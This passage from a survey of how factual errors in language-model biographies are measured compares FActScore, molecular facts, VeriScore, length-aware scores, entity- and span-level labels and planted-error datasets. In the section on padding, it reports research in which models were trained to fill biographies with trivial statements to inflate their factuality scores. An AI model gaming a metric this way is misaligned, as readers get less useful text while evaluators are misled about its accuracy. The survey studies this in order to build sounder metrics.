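Their remedy is the molecular fact, which contains enough context to stand alone and as little extra as possible. A model first uses the information stored in its parameters to check whether several people share the name and what would tell them apart, such as a profession. It then rewrites the fact, here with "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" as its subject.

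Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share names. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, was based on the right person's page. Accuracy rose from 68.7% with atomic facts to 74.7% with molecular ones. On the unsupported claims it rose from 22.4% to 38.8%, so the checker still accepted most of them.

A plainer instruction to make each fact self-contained did slightly better overall, at 76.2%, but it tended to add unnecessary details. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If a source confirms the year without mentioning that the album is a compilation, the checker rejects the whole claim, and the reader may think the year is wrong. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett found this problem in 1.7% of claims with a cautious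 rewriting method and 9.6% with the plainer one. For biographies of 35 facts, that is roughly one such claim in every two biographies with the cautious method and three in each biography with the plainer one.

Song and colleagues abandoned atomic facts in VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes one event or state with the details needed to identify it, and the model that extracts the claims sees the neighbouring sentences. Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, a 2024 evaluator that inherited FActScore's splitting prompt, and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. They were judging which list had the most verifiable content, not which would lead to the most accurate verdicts. *VeriFastScore* (2025) keeps this definition of a claim and speeds up the procedure.

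### Padding and leaving things out

Training can also raise a model's score without adding to its factual knowledge. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to fill biographies with trivial statements. The model's FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after the same training. Training Mistral to repeat easy facts in different words raised its score to 78.0%.

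Core is a filter that sits between splitting and checking. It gives each fact $c_i$ a weight $w_i$ and decides whether to keep it ($x_i = 1$) or drop it ($x_i = 0$), so as to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever } c_i \text{ implies } c_j \text{ or the reverse.}$$

The constraint removes repetition. If the list includes "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", the filter can't also count "Michael Collins was a pilot". (A further constraint limits how many of the kept facts may misstate the original text.) The weight measures how surprising a fact is, given statements $h$ that would be true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists":

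$$w_i = \min_h \left[-\log p(c_i \mid h)\right].$$

Statements that follow from these truisms get almost no weight, and the filter discards them. With Core, the trivial Mistral biographies scored 36.2%, the repetitive ones 21.9%, and GPT-2's trivial ones less than 1%. The normal biographies lost only about four points. Jiang and colleagues did not have people judge whether the filter kept the right facts, and no ordinary chatbot writes like their trained models. But other researchers have already trained models to score well on FActScore, and such training could lead a model to pad its text.

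Core does not penalize a biography for being short. Precision falls towards the end of a text, so a model can score well by giving only the person's nationality and profession. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They advise reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

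Newer results don't always include those numbers. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, which covers FActScore's prompts among others, shows an error rate of 5.6% for GPT-4o and 24.2% for the later o3. It doesn't include how many claims each model made, so readers can't tell whether o3 attempted longer answers.

SAFE introduced a score that takes length into account, and VeriScore adopted it. If $S$ is the number of supported claims in an answer, $|\mathcal{C}|$ the number of all its claims, and $K$ the number of supported claims expected of a full answer, then

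$$P = \frac{S}{|\mathcal{C}|}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with a score of 0 if $S = 0$. Take $K = 30$. A cautious biography with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of one sixth, and scores 0.29. One with 40 claims, 32 of them supported, scores 0.89, even though it contains eight claims without support.

Recall depends on $K$, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower $K$. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops recall and reports the number of supported claims, on the grounds that a median is a poor estimate of how much there is to say. That objection is sound for biographies, since a head of state and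 a person with a four-line Wikipedia entry would share the same $K$.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) builds a separate list of expected facts for each subject. The researchers retrieve passages from Wikipedia, use a model to extract facts from them, and measure how many of these facts the biography covers. On the same 183 people, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall of the six models tested, at 10.9%.

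I am wary of that number's level because the precision figures run from 6.3% to 14.1%, far below what people found for ChatGPT in 2023. Most of the generated claims counted as unsupported because the retrieved passages didn't cover them, so the low scores may reflect gaps in retrieval as much as poor biographies. A list for each subject is still better than a single $K$ if the list is good.

A list of atomic facts treats each fact about a person's life separately. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticises this design because it can't express order or grouping. A biography could name all of a person's employers correctly but in the wrong order, and every fact of the form "she worked for this company" would still pass.

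### A wrong year and an invented crime

The second assumption, that all facts count equally, is the hardest to accept when the biography is about a real person. In a biography of 20 facts, a wrong birth year and an invented murder conviction each lower the score by five percentage points. An error can also count more than once, as in Garcia's case, because the number of facts it affects depends on how the sentence was written and split.

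Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how little the score changes when an answer contains a serious mistake. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then falsify or delete the most important information in each answer. One altered answer makes Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. On open-ended requests, which included 500 biographies, falsifying the key information lowered the average FActScore from 83.6% to 78.8%, while deleting it made no difference.

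Their alternative has a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and checks only the vital ones. On questions with a single answer, precision among vital claims fell from 72.8% to 48.7% after the falsification, a much clearer signal. On open-ended requests, it fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%. A stricter version, which flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support, flagged 73.8% of the falsified open-ended answers but also 52.7% of the untouched ones.

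Wanner and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the lack of agreement on which facts about a person matter most, such as whether an occupation matters more than a birthplace or an achievement. The model therefore marked about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital. Jafari and colleagues face the same difficulty when they weight their expected facts by relevance and salience, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

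Both approaches also define importance by what the person asking wants to know. For Holmen, the importance of a false statement depends on how it could harm him. A false claim about a criminal record might be a minor part of an answer about someone's films and still lead to them losing a job. A score could give more weight to accusations of crime, but someone would have to decide how many wrong birth years equal one false conviction. Reporting such errors separately seems more sensible than hiding that decision in an average.

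### From the rewritten fact back to the text

Even with better weights, each label would still apply to an atomic fact, which is a sentence the model didn't write. The atomic fact "Lanny Flaherty was born in Pensacola, Florida" is false, but its label doesn't show that "Pensacola, Florida" is the only part that is wrong. In the original sentence, the date comes between "born" and the town, so a program must first match the atomic fact to the words it came from in order to underline the error.

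Min and colleagues needed to know which words were wrong when they tested whether models could correct biographies, but the fact labels didn't show this. They had annotators write corrected versions of the sentences, then compared each original with its correction and marked every token as preserved or not preserved. These marks still depend on the editor's style, because someone who rewrites a whole sentence to correct the name of one town will make correct words look wrong.

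## Labels on sentences, spans and entities compared

Labelling the model's own words avoids having to match rewritten facts to the text, but researchers still have to decide how much text each label covers. They have labelled whole passages, sentences, spans of any length, and small units that together cover every word.

### One sentence labelled four ways

The opening sentence about Lanny Flaherty has two errors, the birth date and the birthplace. Four kinds of label record them differently.

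| Unit | Labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Whole sentence: inaccurate | 1 of 1 |
| Atomic fact | American: true; actor: true; born on December 18, 1949: false; born in Pensacola, Florida: false | 2 of 4 |
| Free span | "December 18, 1949" and "Pensacola, Florida" marked as wrong | 5 of 14 words |
| Entity | The date and the place: false; "Lanny Flaherty", "is", "an", "American", "actor", "born", "on", "in", the comma between date and place, and the full stop: true | 2 of 12 units |

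The last row follows the rules of HalluEntity (Yeh et al.), which uses the same sentence as its example. It labels "American" as correct and the date as hallucinated. The birthplace should also be labeled hallucinated, since IBDB lists a town in another state.

A sentence label shows the reader which sentence to check, but it also casts doubt on the correct phrase "American actor", and the label would be the same if only the town were wrong. Atomic facts separate the two false claims from the two true ones, but their labels are not attached to specific words in the original sentence.

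Annotators mark free spans on the original words, and a span can be as long as the error. In the answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, an annotator could mark the whole accusation of murder, which suits someone who has to correct or delete the text. But unmarked text has no label, so a dataset of spans has no list of correct items, which is needed to calculate a false positive rate in the usual way.

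Entity-level annotation labels every piece of the text, so it suits tests of detectors that score a text token by token. However, someone has to divide the text into pieces first, and some errors don't fit inside a single piece. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Messi was never captain for Argentina football team." Messi, the captaincy and the team all exist, so it is unclear which piece an annotator should label false.

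### Passages and sentences

The coarsest label covers a whole answer. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* introduced the PHD benchmark of 300 short articles that ChatGPT wrote about subjects from Wikipedia. An article counts as factual only if evidence supports every claim in it, so one minor error makes it non-factual. The researchers chose this strict rule because a program often needs only to decide quickly whether to discard an answer, search for information and try again.

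The researchers chose 100 subjects from each of three groups, based on the number of Google results. Ten people took the qualifying test for annotators, and three passed. They checked the articles on these subjects against Wikipedia first, and searched the web when they could not settle a claim there. They found errors in 14 of the articles on the best-known subjects, 24 in the middle group and 40 in the least-known group.

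Agreement among the annotators was 0.77 on a measure called kappa, which corrects for chance. If two people agree on a share $p_o$ of the items, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The PHD figure is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each label 85% of units as correct, they will agree on 74.5% of them even if they assign the labels at random. An agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.61.

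A passage label doesn't show how much of the passage is wrong. In PHD, a biography would be labeled non-factual whether it had one wrong date or thirty. The amount of error varies across HalluEntity's 157 biographies, with fewer than 10% of units hallucinated in 54 of them and more than 20% in 44.

Labelling each sentence narrows down where the errors are. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about subjects from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, and labelled all 1,908 sentences. The subjects were sampled from the longest articles to avoid very obscure ones, but only 27.0% of the sentences were accurate. Another 33.1% were "minor inaccurate", meaning partly wrong but still related to the subject, and 39.9% were "major inaccurate", meaning entirely hallucinated.

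Under these definitions, the Flaherty sentence is a minor inaccuracy, and would still be one if only the year were wrong. The label depends on whether the sentence relates to the subject, so it is a poor measure of how many errors the sentence contains or how much harm they could do.

Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. They agreed more when judging only whether a sentence was accurate (kappa 0.748) than when they also had to separate minor from major errors (0.595). When the annotators disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the worse label, which raises the error rate a little.

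*ANAH* (2024), a dataset of answers to questions in English and Chinese, attaches more information to each sentence. Annotators find the relevant passage in a reference document, label the sentence as supported, contradicted, unverifiable or free of facts, and write any needed correction. In one example, the answer credits the mathematician and poet Omar Khayyam with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle", and the correction replaces this with the title of a work he wrote. Because the correction quotes the wrong words, it locates the error more precisely than a sentence label alone.

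Annotation typically takes each annotator 20 minutes per answer, so GPT-4 drafted the roughly 12,000 sentence annotations and people revised them. GPT-4's labels matched theirs 87.0% of the time, and its corrections matched theirs 79.0% of the time.

*ANAH* also presents evidence that errors build on one another. In English, 58.5% of sentences that followed an earlier hallucination also contained one, compared with 14.6% of sentences that had no hallucination before them. But the answers came from two very different sources. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote one answer using a reference document, and an early InternLM model with 7 billion parameters wrote another without one. Hallucinations appeared in 8.8% of the English sentences from GPT-3.5 and 57.0% of those from InternLM.

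The reported figures appear to pool answers from both models. If so, an earlier error is partly a sign that the answer came from the weaker model. Even if errors never led to further errors, an equal mix of the two models' answers would have a hallucination in the second sentence 51% of the time after a wrong first sentence and 24% of the time after a correct one. Pooling could therefore explain more than half of the reported gap.

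### Where an error begins and ends

Annotators who mark free spans must agree on the boundaries of an error as well as its existence. Mishra and colleagues asked 20 students to mark errors in 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, with two students for each answer. The students could mark a phrase or a whole sentence, and they assigned each error to one of six types:

- a wrong entity, such as a false birth date
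- a wrong relation, such as a verb or preposition that reverses the meaning
- a sentence that contradicts the evidence as a whole
- something invented, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick"
- an opinion presented as fact
- a claim that no evidence could confirm or refute

Wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors the students found, so a dataset made only of swapped names and dates would leave out about half of them. However, the requests covered many topics besides people.

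The two students' agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence had an error and 60.3% on the exact type. Mishra and colleagues describe these figures as both kappa scores and percentages, so they are hard to compare with those for other datasets. The dataset marks spans, but the researchers considered span boundaries too subjective to score in their main test of detectors. They gave credit for finding the right type of error in the right sentence.

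The Flaherty sentence shows why boundaries cause trouble. One annotator might mark "December 18, 1949" and "Pensacola, Florida", which is five words. Another might mark everything from "born" to "Florida", which is eight. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words that both people marked divided by the number that either marked:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{5}{8} \approx 0.63.$$

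Both annotators found the same two errors and would give the sentence the same label. But a detector that flagged exactly the words the first annotator marked would have a recall of 63% against those the second annotator marked.

Annotators often disagree in this way. In 2025, SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, included a task on marking hallucinated spans in 14 languages. Forty-three teams took part, and the organisers named high disagreement among annotators as one of the main remaining difficulties.

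A scoring rule can allow for differences in span boundaries, but the score then depends on the rule. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to find errors in texts and compared two ways of matching the models' spans to the true ones. The average F1 was 44.4% when any overlap counted as a match, and 36.8% when a language model judged whether both spans referred to the same error. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. Span scores can therefore be useful for comparing models even when the scores themselves are hard to interpret.

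### How HalluEntity labels a biography

Fixed units give annotators less freedom to choose boundaries. Yeh and colleagues built HalluEntity from ChatGPT's responses about the 183 people in Min and colleagues' study. Removing the refusals left 157 biographies, each with a list of atomic facts that people had already labelled.

They treated supported facts as true and all others as false, including the 8.3% labelled "irrelevant". Grouping irrelevant facts with unsupported ones is reasonable because most of them depend on an unsupported fact, but a true statement can then count as a hallucination, as with the descriptions of two television shows in the sentence about Ylona Garcia.

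GPT-4o then transferred the labels to the biography. Its instructions included two examples that the researchers had labelled by hand, and the procedure was as follows:

1. Split the biography into words.
2. Use the atomic facts as a guide to merge words into meaningful units, so that "December 18, 1949" is one unit instead of three.
3. Look for facts with the same structure, such as "Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949" and "Flaherty was born in Pensacola, Florida". Give the parts that differ the labels of their facts.
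4. If a fact has no such partner, choose the most informative unit in the sentence and give it the fact's label.
5. Label all remaining units as true, including neutral words such as "he" and "on".

Pronouns always count as correct, because "he" in a biography usually refers to the person in the request. If a model credits Flaherty with another person's prize, the label therefore goes on the prize.

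The researchers checked the whole dataset and discussed any differences. When GPT-4o had labelled a unit as true but the original annotators had found no support for it on Wikipedia, the researchers searched Google and changed the label if necessary. This corrects some errors caused by gaps in Wikipedia, but only where GPT-4o disagreed with the original label.

GPT-4o's labels agree with the corrected labels at a kappa of 0.940. This is much higher than for the other datasets, but agreement was easier to reach because the researchers were editing a draft rather than labelling the text independently. They also checked whether the new labels matched the old fact labels, so a mistake in the old labels could carry over without lowering the kappa.

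When Yeh and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on a sample of biographies, the units were less stable than the labels. Labels agreed almost perfectly where the runs produced the same unit (kappa 0.984), but the Jaccard similarity of the units was 0.813. The two handmade examples are not fully consistent either, since one splits "her acting career" into "her" and "acting career", while the other keeps "his roles in soap operas" as a single unit.

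The finished dataset has 18,785 units, or about 120 per biography, and 5,452 of them are distinct. Of all the units, 15% are hallucinated, an average of about 18 per biography. Yeh and colleagues also used software to identify parts of speech and named entities, then calculated what share of each kind of word belongs to a hallucinated unit.

| Kind of word | In a hallucinated unit |
|---|---|
| Prepositions | 11.7% |
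| Names of people | 13.4% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Nouns | 33.6% |
| Numbers | 36.2% |

Names of people have the lowest rate of any type of named entity, probably because the request supplies the most frequent name. The high rate for numbers fits the argument that models have to guess arbitrary facts. Neutral words count as true, so the rate for prepositions probably comes from those inside longer units, such as the "of" in the name of a university, which take the label of the whole unit.

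Errors are also more common towards the ends of sentences. Hallucinated words make up 9% of the first six words in sentences, 25% of the middle and 36% of the last six. The Flaherty sentence is an extreme case, with no wrong words in its first six and five in its last six.

Biographical sentences in English tend to open with a name or a pronoun and put dates and places later. The request supplies the name, and the labelling rules count every pronoun as correct, which partly explains the low error rate at the beginning. Testing whether a model also becomes less reliable as a sentence goes on would require comparing the same kind of detail, such as birth years, at different positions.

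### Why the 15% depends on how the text is cut

The 15% is hard to interpret because most of HalluEntity's units are not named entities. One of the two handmade examples is the beginning of a biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew. The first sentence calls her an American actress and singer and gives her date and place of birth. The second says her television and film career began in the late 1960s. The labels mark "American", "singer", the date and the place as false. The same four labels can give an error rate anywhere from 14% to 50%, depending on which units are counted.

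| What to count | Labelled false | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units, including punctuation | 4 | 29 | 14% |
| Units without punctuation | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| Words | 7 | 32 | 22% |
| Units with specific content | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Atomic facts | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The ten units with specific content are her name, her nationality, the two professions, the date, the place, "acting career", "the late 1960s", "television shows" and "films". The other 19 are punctuation and words such as "is", "on" and "appearing". If a text has $w$ wrong units, $c$ correct ones with specific content and $n$ neutral ones, the error rate is

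$$r = \frac{w}{w + c + n}.$$

The values of $w$ and $c$ depend mostly on what the model wrote about McAndrew, but $n$ depends mostly on grammar and on how the annotator divides the text. Here, adding 19 neutral units lowers the rate from 40% to 14%.

Min and colleagues found support for 58.3% of the atomic facts in the ChatGPT biographies from which HalluEntity comes, so about 42% counted as errors. In HalluEntity, the error rate is 15%. Yeh and colleagues corrected some of the original labels, but they don't report enough changes to suggest that the corrections could explain the drop. Most of the difference probably comes from counting units like "is" and "on".

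Counting words instead of units also changes the hallucination rate. About 18% of the words outside named entities are hallucinated. Named entities make up about a quarter of all words, and the rate within them is often above 30%. If it were 30%, the rate over all words would be about 21%. The rate per word is higher than the rate per unit because wrong units, such as dates and place names, tend to be longer than correct ones, such as "is".

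The counting method can change which types of entity seem unreliable. Qiu and colleagues calculated an entity-level hallucination rate from atomic facts, counting a named entity as hallucinated if it appeared in a false fact. By this method, "Lanny Flaherty" is counted as hallucinated twice, because his name appears in both false facts about his birth. They found notable hallucination rates for entities related to people, whereas names of people had the lowest rate of any type of named entity in HalluEntity. The two studies used different texts, but the difference in counting alone could produce such a contrast.

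The right rate to use depends on the purpose. The rate for atomic facts is the right one for deciding how far to trust ChatGPT's biographies, because knowing that words like "is" are correct doesn't help readers. The 15% rate describes the task of a detector that must score every part of the text. It also sets the chance level for AUPRC, so detector scores from datasets with different units are not comparable.

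### Natural errors and planted ones

HalluEntity's errors are natural, meaning that a model made them while answering an ordinary request. Qiu and colleagues point out that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different for every model and expensive to label. They have become rarer since 2023. At gpt-5-thinking's error rates for biographies, an annotator would have to check about 27 claims to find one error when the model can't browse the web, and about 100 when it can.

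The alternative is to start with a correct text and plant errors in it. The dataset's creators then know which words are wrong without checking every fact. *Hallu Verse 25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) did this with sentences from the English, Arabic and Turkish Wikipedia pages of people listed in Wikidata. GPT-4 picked factual sentences from each page and introduced a wrong entity, a wrong relation or a larger false statement into each one. The error type was random, so that all three would be well represented.

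Two native speakers of each language then compared the altered sentences with the originals. They named the type of error and rejected any pair with bad grammar or no real error. This left 1,310 English, 828 Arabic and 978 Turkish sentences, with kappas of 0.748, 0.719 and 0.805 respectively. Because the annotators could see what GPT-4 had changed, the kappas measure agreement on how to classify a known error, which is easier than finding one.

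Some of the edits resemble natural mistakes, such as one that changes the founder of Indonesia's National Awakening Party into the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan. Others are absurd. In one, a contemporary of Muhammad wins the Nobel Prize for Physics, and in another, *Time* magazine calls a film director named Bergman the first director to discover life on Mars. A detector could reject the absurd edits without any information about the subject, but that wouldn't help it catch a birth date that is seven years off. The altered English sentences are also slightly longer than the originals, at 35.6 tokens compared with 33.4, so a detector trained on them might learn to flag sentences for being long.

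HaluText, the text part of the dataset that Qiu and colleagues released in 2026, is larger and has more safeguards. Its main part has 18,024 altered examples in English and 8,922 in Chinese, based on passages from Wikipedia and question-answering datasets. Models from three families planted the errors by transferring facts from one entity to another, changing numbers and dates, or inventing details. Each example then had to get a high score from all three models. In a manual check of 100 English examples, 98.2% of the planted errors were valid.

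The researchers also sorted the errors into obvious, moderate and subtle. One moderate example describes the Indian actress Tina Datta as Bangladeshi and moves her career from Hindi to Marathi television. But the categories don't match how hard the errors are to detect. On average, the tested models caught 87.5% of obvious examples, 76.7% of moderate ones and 81.6% of subtle ones. One possible reason is that some subtle examples add a false detail, such as a made-up magazine citation, which may stand out more than a changed nationality.

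Even in texts with known errors, finding the wrong words is harder than noticing that something is wrong. GPT-5.4 had 71.3% accuracy in judging whether an English text contained a hallucination, with half a point for answering "uncertain", but its F1 for locating the wrong spans was 42.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on both tasks, with 84.9% accuracy and an F1 of 73.0%. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

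Planted errors are useful only if performance on them predicts performance on natural ones. Qiu and colleagues tested the same 14 models on natural errors from three other datasets. For English, the correlation between accuracy on planted and natural errors was 0.95, which is good evidence that HaluText can rank models. The correlation for recall was 0.70, so a model that catches many planted errors is less certain to catch many natural ones. Detectors based on token probabilities may also transfer differently, because a second model inserts the planted error, such as a wrong date, into someone else's sentence, and the error doesn't come from the original writer's uncertainty.

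Planted errors can also differ from natural ones in their mix of types. Mishra and colleagues trained a detector on planted errors of six types in roughly equal shares of about 15% each, whereas wrong entities made up nearly half of the natural errors in their own test data. Equal shares give the detector enough examples of the rare types to learn them, but they would be misleading as a description of the errors models make.

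Whoever builds a dataset with planted errors also chooses its overall error rate. The full version of HaluText pairs every altered text with a correct one, so half of its texts have errors. A detector's precision will therefore look better on HaluText than on natural text in which errors are rarer.

Planted errors are better for measuring recall, because the complete list of errors is known in advance. Obeso and colleagues used them to find out how many errors their labelling procedure missed. Natural errors are needed to estimate how often models make errors and how many false alarms a reader will see. The 157 biographies in HalluEntity contain about 18 wrong units each, but a model from 2023 wrote them, so they can't be used to estimate either number for current models.

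## False relations between real entities, and two people merged into one

An entity label works well when a single name or number is wrong, like the birth date in the sentence about Lanny Flaherty. But a biography can be false even when everything it names is real. A relational error states a false connection between real people, places or dates, and a merged identity combines the lives of two people who share a name. In both cases it is unclear which words an annotator should mark.

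### Four ways to mark a false relation

Obeso and colleagues published a random sample of 50 spans from the text they labelled. One is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, but the claim would be false if it never elected the person, or if it elected them in a different year, such as 1950. An annotator could follow any of four rules when labelling this span.

| Rule | Marked if the academy never elected her | Marked if it elected her in 1950 |
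|---|---|---|
| Last-named entity | "1946" | "1946" |
| Verb | "elected" | "elected" |
| Whole clause | all nine words from "elected" to "1946" | the same nine words |
| Each entity that is wrong in context | "National Academy of Sciences" and "1946" | "1946" |

The sentence has eleven words, so the share of wrong words can be anywhere from 9% to 82%, depending on the rule.

A detector's task also depends on which rule it follows. Marking the verb works poorly if the detector runs while the model is still generating text. At "She was elected", nothing false has appeared, because the sentence could still name a society that did elect her. The false statement is complete by "1946", so the last-named entity is a sensible place for a warning. But if the academy never elected her, a warning on the year could lead an editor to look for the correct date of an election that never took place.

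Marking the whole clause avoids this, but it also labels "to" and "the" as hallucinated. A detector that flagged only "1946" would then have found just one of nine wrong words. Obeso and colleagues avoid this penalty by giving each span the highest score of any token in it, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag the span. But a long correct span has more tokens that could cause a false positive.

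Only the context rule distinguishes an invented election from a real one with the wrong year. It also requires the most knowledge from the annotator, who has to know what really happened. If no source mentions an election, the annotator can't tell which column of the table applies.

Obeso and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4, which labelled their text, to extract only the name, date or number itself, and to count it as correct only if it was also correct in the context of the sentence. If the model followed both instructions literally, it would label "National Academy of Sciences" as unsupported, and a reader could think that no such academy exists.

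Claude sometimes ignored the first instruction and marked a whole phrase. In one of Obeso and colleagues' test sets, the median span is 5 tokens long and the 90th percentile is 13. When they looked at the longer spans, they found that many came from relational errors that Claude could not attribute to a single entity. Other long spans are long entities, such as a full journal reference. Four of the 50 spans in the random sample contain a verb. A person who checked another 50 spans agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them, but this check did not cover where the spans should begin and end.

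Obeso and colleagues defend entity labels by arguing that false claims typically contain an invented or misused entity. That is plausible for dates and prizes, but less so for causes. Another span in their sample describes a treaty that the Senate never ratified "due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Even if the Senate never ratified the treaty and Jackson opposed it, the statement is false if the treaty failed for another reason. The error would then be in "due to", which is not an entity under any usual definition.

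Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the more extreme example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so a checker that splits the sentence into atomic facts will accept both and miss the false causal link. Chiang and Lee add that neither their metric nor earlier ones measure this kind of error.

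### Errors that follow from other errors

Flaherty was born in July 1942 and died in February 2024, at 81. Suppose the answer about him had also given his age at death as 74, which is the right age for someone born on December 18, 1949. The model would have made one mistake about his birth and then worked out his age correctly from it.

Whether this is one error or two depends on the purpose. Someone correcting the text has to change both numbers, but someone studying how often a model invents facts might count only the birth date. Min and colleagues label facts that depend on an earlier false one "irrelevant", which distinguishes them from the original error, although both lower the score. Dependent errors may be harder to detect from a model's uncertainty, since 74 is a likely continuation once 1949 is in the text.

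Gunjal and Durrett add context to a fact so that it can stand alone, but this can create further dependent errors if the added detail is false. If a program rewrote "Flaherty was American" as "Lanny Flaherty, the actor born in 1949, was American", a careful checker would reject a true statement about his nationality because the birth year is wrong. If the program added the same year to every fact, that one error could make the whole biography look invented.

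### Labelling the link between two words

Relational errors lie in how words are connected, so one remedy is to label the connections. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, label them using QASemConsistency. This method splits a sentence into question-answer pairs, each linking a predicate (a verb or an event noun, such as "death") to one argument, such as who, where or when.

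The idea comes from a way of writing sentences in logic as statements about events. The sentence about the academy becomes

$$\exists e\,[\text{Electing}(e) \wedge \text{Who}(e, \text{she}) \wedge \text{To}(e, \text{academy}) \wedge \text{When}(e, 1946)],$$

which means that there was an event $e$ that was an election, and that it was hers, to the academy, in 1946. QASemConsistency would turn this into three pairs, roughly as follows:

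- Who was elected? She
- What was someone elected to? The National Academy of Sciences
- When was someone elected? In 1946

If the academy elected her in 1950, only the third pair is wrong, so the label goes on the link between "elected" and "1946". This works like the context rule, but the label also shows which statement about 1946 is false. The method can also handle causes, since "why" is one of the possible questions.

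Cattan and colleagues give the example of a news summary about a paraglider who fell. The summary says the fall happened in the Annalong Valley, but the article mentions the valley only as the area where the rescue team had been training, about 30 miles from the fall. A check for invented names would miss this error, but a check of question-answer pairs finds it because the article does not support "Where did someone fall? in the Annalong Valley".

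Question-answer pairs also limit how much a false premise affects the judgment of other facts. Another summary describes an inquest into the death of a man "who died of measles", although the source left the cause of death open. When Cattan and colleagues split this summary into FActScore's atomic facts, the source supported only one of five. When they used question-answer pairs, it supported about half, because the man's death could be marked as supported separately from the unsupported claim that measles caused it.

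Three crowd workers labelled each of 3,098 pairs from news summaries, search engine answers, and biographies from Min and colleagues' data. For 27% of the predicates, the source supported some pairs but not others, which a single label on the verb would have hidden. The workers' agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.8 on the biographies and 0.72 on the news summaries, compared with 0.35 in an earlier project that had people mark wrong tokens in summaries from the same collection.

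Part of this improvement comes from giving the workers less to decide. A program had already chosen the pairs, so they only had to answer yes or no and didn't have to draw boundaries. The program also makes mistakes, with an F1 of about 76% for verbs and 72% for nouns on standard tests. The method helps locate errors, but it had no clear advantage in ranking whole biographies. When people compared 16 pairs of biographies, their preferences had a correlation of 0.71 with the QASemConsistency scores and 0.67 with FActScore, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few pairs.

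Splitting an event into pairs can also hide a relational error. Suppose the academy elected her in 1950 and a different society elected her in 1946. It is then true that someone elected her, that she was elected to the academy, and that she was elected in 1946. All three pairs have support, but the original sentence is false, because it describes a single election:

$$\exists e\,[A(e) \wedge B(e)] \quad\text{is a stronger claim than}\quad \exists e\,A(e)\,\wedge\,\exists e\,B(e).$$

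Cattan and colleagues' workers could avoid this mistake because they saw the original sentence next to the pairs. The team's automatic checkers compare one pair at a time with the source, so they might accept all three pairs.

### The two Dick Hanleys

A generated biography can also combine true facts about different people into a false account of one person. Chiang and Lee asked Llama 2 for a biography of Dick Hanley and gave it passages from Wikipedia. The model described Hanley as a swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer was born in 1936, but the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was an American football coach.

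Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in this biography, so its FActScore is 100% when all of Wikipedia is used as the source. Min and colleagues' estimator searches only the page of a subject chosen in advance, so it would mark the coach's death date as unsupported in a biography of the swimmer. But a request for "Dick Hanley" alone doesn't specify which man's page to search.

The score tests whether, for each fact $a$, there is some person $p$ of that name whose page supports it. A reader takes the text to mean that one person fits all the facts:

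$$\forall a\,\exists p:\ \text{page}(p)\text{ supports }a \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \exists p\,\forall a:\ \text{page}(p)\text{ supports }a.$$

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambiguated"), tests something close to the second statement:

1. Put two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might take them to be about the same person.
2. Link each group to the real person who fits it best.
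3. Check the facts in each group only against that person's page.

If the facts $\mathcal{A}_y$ of a biography $y$ fall into $N$ groups $\mathcal{A}_{y,1}, \dots, \mathcal{A}_{y,N}$, and $C_i^*$ is the page linked to group $i$, then

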